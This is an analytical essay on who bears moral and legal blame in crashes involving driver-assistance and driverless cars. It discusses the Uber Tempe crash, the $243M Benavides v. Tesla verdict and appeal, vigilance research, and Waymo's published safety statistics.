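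Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany where an automated car should drive between two other road users. Participants chose from 99 positions on a slider. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash so that fewer people would die if one happened. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the automated car, and in a follow-up with 108 of them, 92% knew the middle was safest for its passengers. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People might be less generous when buying a car than when moving a slider.

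Kauppinen argues that people who voluntarily create a risk should bear more of it than bystanders, so counting deaths alone does not settle the matter. Someone who uses a self-driving car has chosen to bring a heavy, fast machine among other people, knowing that it might go wrong. She may have done nothing blameworthy, but if someone has to be harmed, it is fairer that she is harmed than a person sunbathing in a park. The programmer has no special duty to either, so the car should protect the sunbather by default. Since a careful user bears only a little responsibility, Kauppinen suggests the car might even choose at random, with perhaps a four-fifths chance of endangering the user and a one-fifth chance of endangering the sunbather.

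Kauppinen is writing about crashes that have become unavoidable, but the same reasoning seems to apply to lane position. In the invented example, it favours the middle of the lane, where more people die in total but fewer cyclists do. He allows other moral considerations to outweigh this preference, but does not say how many extra passenger deaths would be too many. His argument is also weaker for a child in the back seat, who did not choose to be there.

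Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user whose car crashes has done only what other users do, and has been unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may excuse her from blame but not from bearing the risk she chose to create. He also cites Nyholm's comparison of a car's user to a manager, who shares responsibility for other people's work. If that comparison holds for a passenger who does nothing, it should hold more strongly for a driver who has agreed to watch the road.

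## The view that the supervising driver is to blame

The driver of a car with a Level 2 system has accepted the job of supervising it, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car has only chosen to get in. Many people think this is enough to put the blame on the driver when he fails to supervise.

The case against the supervising driver begins with the manufacturer's instructions. A Tesla owner has to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen while the car is parked, and each time he switches it on, the car displays a message instructing him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. If he continues to use the system, he has agreed to those terms. He can usually meet them, too, as Huang did when he twice corrected the swerve at Mountain View.

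The driver also knows when he isn't watching the road, and the manufacturer doesn't. Tesla's engineers could predict in 2018 that some drivers would look at their phones, but not that a particular man would be doing so at 9:27 one morning. He knew, and he could end the danger by looking up. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the least expense. Here that party seems to be the driver, since looking at the road takes so little effort.

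Consistent behaviour strengthens this argument in one respect, because a driver can learn where the car errs. Huang had complained about the car's behaviour at this same gore, so he had a more specific warning than an owner's manual could give. On this view, the steering error was a known hazard, like a sharp bend, and he was at fault for not dealing with it.

People who reject this conclusion can accept nearly all of the argument. They say that humans are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and that designers know this, so a company that relies on a watching driver can expect that safeguard to fail at a fairly steady rate. Huang's two corrections show that he could catch the error, but not that he would catch it every time.

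### How well people supervise automation

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they were missing noticeably more of the jumps. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industry, where designers automate whatever they can because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to watch for rare failures, a job people do badly.

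Drivers also learn from experience that looking away is usually harmless. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. After a month with a Volvo that steered and controlled its own speed, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to take their hands off the wheel or do something else. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, 14 people new to Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They got quicker at responding, usually by nudging the wheel, which stops the warning but doesn't require the driver to look up for long.

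Drivers also need time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for people holding a device. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 260 feet in 2.7 seconds. In most such experiments, an alert prompts the driver to take over, but Autosteer gave Huang no alert when it lost the lane.

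Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, examined about 19,000 occasions on which drivers of 21 Teslas switched Autopilot off. Nearly half of these were in tricky situations, and the drivers generally stayed alert enough to handle them. But they were early owners who knew that researchers were filming them. Autopilot may also have made mistakes often enough to keep them alert.

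Better automation could make supervision worse if drivers relax as mistakes become rarer. Suppose that one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles and its nervous driver misses 1 in 10,000 of them, which leads to a crash every 100,000 miles. A better system makes such a mistake only every 1,000 miles, but its relaxed driver misses 1 in 50. It crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as the first system, despite making a hundredth as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, and real attention may not fall off so steeply, but the example shows how a driver's ability to catch a mistake can depend on the system as well as the driver.

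This research is a better excuse for some drivers than for others. Nearly everyone's mind wanders after an hour of trying to concentrate, but a driver who picks up a phone has made a choice, even if the automation made it tempting. The distinction matters much less for the designer, since both behaviors are predictable.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an automated driving system that was still under development. The system did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Rafaela Vasquez was the operator that night, and she was alone in the car. The case for blaming her is in some ways stronger than the case for blaming Huang, because she was paid to watch the road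 and Herzberg had not agreed to the risk.

The car was travelling at the 45 mph speed limit when Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a place with no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs how the software classified her. Most of the classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
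|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

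The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but its repeated changes of classification were as harmful as the wrong labels. A system uses an object's earlier positions to predict where it is going. Uber's software stopped using those positions whenever it changed the classification, so after each change it treated Herzberg as something that had just appeared and was standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It did not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would try to cross. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as Fortune (2019) reported. Presumably the software would have had similar trouble with anyone else who pushed a bicycle across the road there.

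About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to hold off braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking.

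A rough calculation from those limits suggests that the car needed about 140 feet to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking Herzberg for three and a half seconds, but it still predicted that she would move along the next lane.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up again about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Phone records show she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was looking at a work phone with an Uber messaging program on it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

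The agency gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had removed the second operator who used to share the work. The argument that only the driver can know when her attention has lapsed is weak in this case, because Uber could have found out how its operators behaved by watching the recordings.

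Uber later told investigators that revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, which suggests that the task was within the company's abilities.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

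Prosecutors have also charged people driving their own cars. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

These outcomes are weak evidence that the driver deserves most of the blame, because criminal negligence is much easier to prove against one person with a phone than against a company in which dozens of people each made part of a decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls people in Vasquez's position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The term fits Vasquez only partly, since she could have kept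 her eyes on the road.

### The Key Largo crash

Civil juries can divide fault by percentages, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, from his office about 100 miles away. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was talking to an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. His car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 62 mph. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

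Many of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Beth Bloom set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot was on. Its cruise control would not go above 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

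The driver told police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign." He later testified that it was his job to stop at signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. One of the plaintiffs' own experts agreed that in the last five seconds, the driver was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

But McGee also testified that he thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car. And Tesla had plenty of information about how he drove. In the three months he had owned the car, it had given him 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off when a driver ignores repeated warnings. He could cancel a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive, and he often did. He had already had one strikeout on the fatal trip and was one chime away from another. This weakens the argument that only the driver knows when he isn't paying attention. Tesla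 could not see McGee reach for his phone, but the car had recorded his persistent inattention and kept letting him turn Autopilot back on.

Tesla also let the driver use Autopilot on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road, though its manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged, but Tesla did not respond. NHTSA later criticised Autopilot for combining strong control of the car with weak checks on the driver, and considered its name misleading.

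### The recovered data

The car detected more than its driver did. Before the crash, it registered the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, showing a visual alert but giving no reason.

Tesla had maintained that it could not recover important Autopilot data from the car. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the data with a hacker's help, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*. Tesla says this part of the trial was an unfair distraction. In its August 2025 motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that Bloom had rejected the accusation that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found no prejudice to the plaintiffs. But in October 2025 she sanctioned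 the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

How Tesla handled the data is a separate question from whether its car was defective. The data show that the car's sensors were not the problem, but not that the car should have braked. A system that brakes for everything it detects near the road will often brake unnecessarily. One of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. The argument that the car should have warned the driver seems stronger, because an unnecessary chime does much less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop.

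### The verdict

Before the trial, Tesla told NPR that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (WYSU, 2025). In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

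In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Insurance Journal (2026) that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

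### The appeal

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding in the dark, had overridden the cruise control, and was feeling around on the floor for a phone. It also argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have saved the victims, and that a manufacturer is not an insurer against reckless customers. Curley (2026) reports for the legal news service Law360 that Tesla was still making this argument on 9 November.

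The plaintiffs said the car lacked a restriction on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, answers that none of the three was standard in 2019. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The brief also warns that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane could brake for a hazard that isn't there and be hit from behind.

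Tesla's argument is strong on the braking but weaker on the other two features. Tesla says in its motion that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable 2019 car with *all* of these features. But a reasonable alternative design does not have to be the industry custom, and General Motors had been selling two of the three features since 2017. Its Super Cruise system used a camera to watch the driver's face and a map to restrict the system to certain divided highways.

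It is harder to say whether those two features would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But a car that steers itself gives a driver more confidence to bend down to the floor at 62 mph. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, thought that the stricter lockout Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day. This seems to be the plaintiffs' most convincing argument about cause, because it depends on his record that day and not on guesses about his state of mind.

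The Chamber also objects that nobody thinks every car needs these features. The plaintiffs demand them of the Model S only because it had Autopilot, so Tesla would have been legally safer if it had offered no driver assistance. This is less strange than the Chamber suggests. A chainsaw needs a guard that a handsaw does not, because it is more dangerous. If Autopilot makes drivers less attentive, it is reasonable to ask its maker to counteract that. The Chamber's worry would be more serious if the required safeguards were so expensive that manufacturers withdrew systems that save lives on balance.

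There is a similar disagreement about warnings. The Chamber says that Tesla had no duty to warn anyone that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone is dangerous. That danger is obvious, but it was less obvious that a car on Autopilot might detect a parked vehicle and still drive into it. Tesla replies that it did warn of Autopilot's limits and that McGee did not read the warnings. Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the victims' side told the appeals court McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was. McGee's own testimony partly supports both sides. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and he said that Elon Musk's claims had no effect on his decision to buy it.

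Tesla's best chance is probably on punitive damages. Florida allows them in product cases only for a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeals court rejected them over another Autopilot crash because the system was state-of-the-art and Tesla had warned against misusing it. Jay DeSanto of the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award is baseless because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because a party can behave very badly and still be only a minor contributor to a crash.

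Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, and the size of the award depends on a dispute over which compensatory figure to use. If it is Tesla's share, the limit is $127.71 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in all. If it is the full $129 million, as Bloom calculated, the limit is $387 million and the award can stand. The Chamber points out that under her method, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss could owe $10,000 in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to cut the award if it does not throw out the verdict.

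In *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, Curley (2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disputes the claim that liability hurts innovation. The association told the court that the prospect of liability encourages companies to build safer products. Liability could have both effects, and the briefs offer little evidence about which is larger for driver assistance. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

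### What a car's log can settle

The car's data showed that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, and similar data are central to newer disputes. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who lived there. The driver told investigators that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, was engaged. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to IBTimes UK. Avila's family is suing Tesla over the design of the software.

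If the full log confirms Elluswamy's account, it will be strong evidence against the claim that the software sped the car up. It would not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator, who may have mistaken it for the brake or panicked at something the car did. Until outsiders can examine the log, his account is also a defendant's description of evidence it holds. After the Key Largo case, a court may want to see the data for itself.

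On 30 September 2026, a Tesla Model X in Naples, Florida, left the road, hit a traffic-signal pole and overturned, killing a 50-year-old passenger. Tesla told NHTSA that its data confirmed a driver-assistance system was engaged, according to UA.News' *Tesla підтвердила активність Autopilot або FSD під час смертельної ДТП у Флориді*, a Ukrainian summary of Electrek's reporting. But the company, citing confidentiality, withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain. Knowing that the system was on is not enough to judge whether it was at fault. Investigators also need to know what it detected, what it did and how the driver responded.

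### How people divide blame between driver and car

Experiments suggest that jurors' intuitions favour the machine when a human has also made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

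This does not necessarily conflict with the experiments in which people judged machines more harshly than humans for the same mistake, because those mostly compared a human driver with a machine driver, each acting alone. When the two share a car, people can blame a careless human, and they seem to treat the machine's failure as something the human should have dealt with.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take the difficulty of supervision into account when they assign blame. Participants recognised that automation had left the driver less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed the driver most. So people do not blame the driver simply because they are unaware of the research on attention. Telling jurors that people supervise automation badly may change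 their minds less than one might expect.

Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggested that national regulation might be needed instead. But the participants in their experiments read short stories, which is very different from sitting through a trial, and the Key Largo verdict only partly fits the prediction. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, as the experiments would suggest, but also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

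## The view that a fleet safer than human drivers is not to blame for rare deaths

Some people think blame should depend on the safety record of the whole fleet, not on a single death. If the fleet injures and kills fewer people than human drivers would have over the same miles, they would not blame anyone for the deaths that remain. Their reason is that a jury hears about one crash but learns nothing about the people who are alive because an automated car braked when a human driver would have been looking at a phone, since nobody knows who those people are.

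Defenders of this view argue that because all driving is dangerous, developers and regulators can choose only between policies that will each hurt some people, and should choose the one that does the least harm. Some people will still die, just as some patients still die after a hospital adopts a better operation. Engineers call the danger that remains after reasonable precautions "residual risk". On this view, a death that results from it is terrible, but nobody has done anything wrong.

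In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry adopted a version of this argument. It said that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, the commission said, technically unavoidable residual risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road. Positive risk balance began as an ethical claim about total harm and has since also become a technical requirement. People tend to forget that the commission attached two conditions to it. The protection of individuals comes before utilitarian calculation, and only unavoidable risks are excused.

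Supporters add that waiting for safer cars leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made this argument early, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They tested 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Early introduction nearly always saved more lives, in some scenarios hundreds of thousands more, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait and because, in the model, the cars improve faster once they are in use.

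The result depends on the public continuing to accept the cars after the first deaths. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, point out that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. One was Uber's crash in Tempe. The other was in San Francisco in 2023, when a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company that introduces its cars too early could therefore delay the benefits for everyone.

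Tesla used the aggregate argument a week after Walter Huang's death. In a blog post, *An Update on Last Week's Accident* (2018), it said there was one death for every 320 million miles driven in Teslas with Autopilot hardware, against one for every 86 million miles in American vehicles generally. It added, correctly, that nobody knows about the accidents that didn't happen. But the comparison showed almost nothing about the effect of Autopilot, because it covered all driving in cars with the hardware, whether or not Autopilot was on, and it set new, expensive cars against a national average that included old cars and motorcycles. Better evidence has since come from a different kind of car.

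### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs Level 4 robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison between its crashes and those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

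| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
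| Injury crash, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

(The counts in the first three rows are approximate, because they come from working backwards from the published rates and differences.)

A fleet's crash rate matters more than its total number of crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, but the company had also put many more cars on the road. Most of the crashes were minor, and many happened while the Waymo was stopped.

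The figure for serious crashes is the most striking in the table, but also the least certain, because it rests on only three events. A rough calculation that accounts only for chance suggests the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

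Waymo counts all its own crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that NHTSA requires from every company operating automated cars. It takes human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates, and human mileage from official traffic data. For both groups, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Two human drivers who collide have both had a crash, so counting the collision once would make human driving look almost twice as safe as it is.

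Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries. It also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common on dense streets. Both adjustments are reasonable, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can check them.

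The comparison with human drivers has limits. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot compare its cars with human drivers at the same time of day. None of its cities gets much snow. The results also combine all of its software versions since the service began, so a recent version could be better or worse than the average.

The largest omission is freeways. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few freeway miles, so the results do not necessarily apply to a road like the one where Huang died. In July 2026 the company recalled cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi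 robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, says that California barred Waymo from its freeways that November after such incidents.

The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. This is the right comparison for judging what happens to a city when robotaxis replace some of its present drivers, but it is less useful to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi. Waymo has a model of an attentive driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so Waymo cannot work out their crash rate. Even so, to match an 82% reduction, a driver's injury-crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average. Few people are probably that safe, especially since the figures include crashes that other drivers cause.

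### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so their study is a check from outside Waymo, although it relies on the company's mileage figures. To account for unreported human crashes, Waymo adds them to the human total, whereas the institute's researchers removed trivial incidents from the robotaxis' total.

They started with 1,692 reports about Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, which left 736. The researchers read the description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, of which 64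 involved Waymos with nobody driving.

Those Waymos had covered about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

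The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, so the true rate could easily be much lower or higher. Waymo's newer figures, which cover over five times as many miles, are more reassuring on both points.

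Waymo's estimated safety benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark used. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The gap is probably mainly because their figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busiest streets. Waymo's rate is lower than both benchmarks, so it seems safe to conclude that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but how many fewer is much less certain.

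Empty cars account for some of the difference. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, and four-fifths of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with just over half of those involving occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

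Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A company that wants people to excuse a death because its fleet is safe on average first has to publish the data needed to calculate that average.

### Deaths in crashes involving a Waymo

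In October 2026 the Los Angeles Times described three fatal crashes, each involving an empty driverless Waymo, and reported that the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A speeding car hit a line of vehicles stopped at a red light, including a Waymo, and killed a dog and a passenger in one of the other vehicles. According to Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, this was the first fatal crash in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. The speeding car was a Tesla travelling at about 98 mph, according to *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a page by the law firm Hastings & Hastings. The Waymo was stationary, so no change to its driving policy would have made much difference.

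In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona*, 2025). According to Waymo's account to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the robotaxi was travelling at 8 mph, signalling and slowing to turn right into a parking lot, and giving way to a pedestrian crossing the entrance.

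Late on 7 August 2026, a man stepped into Maple Avenue in Dallas, away from a crosswalk. A Waymo coming from the other direction detected him about 150 feet ahead and began to slow from 24 mph in case he crossed into its lane, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. An SUV travelling at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone then hit the man and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. He struck the left rear side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph. Both vehicles stopped, and the man died in hospital. Alvarez reports that the police said nobody was at fault.

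Much of the detail about Tempe and Dallas comes from Waymo, though police and security footage support the outline of what happened in Dallas. If the accounts are right, none of these three people died because an automated car made a mistake. Their deaths are therefore a weak test of the argument, which is hardest to defend when a car's mistake kills someone but the fleet as a whole has saved lives. The San Francisco and Tempe crashes are presumably also two of the three events in Waymo's "serious injury or death" row. If so, that row contains very little evidence about Waymo's own errors.

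In nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record, one vehicle hit another from behind. There is little sign that robotaxis make such crashes more common by braking in ways that might surprise the drivers behind them. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos about 40% less often than they did human drivers, but the numbers were small enough that the difference might be due to chance.

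### The Santa Monica crash

A crash that killed nobody is a better test. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned onto 24th Street. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the car and the school, describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign on the other side of the street. The girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the large SUV in front, into the Waymo's path.

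The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked and hit the girl with its front right. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Santa Monica police said she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

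Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared her a much worse injury.

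The comparison seems to assume that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared. Critics would reply that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. The street was next to a school at drop-off time, and a line of stopped cars, with children likely to get out of them, hid part of the road. In the *ODI Resume* (2026) opening its investigation, NHTSA said it would consider whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the time, the place and the children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools.

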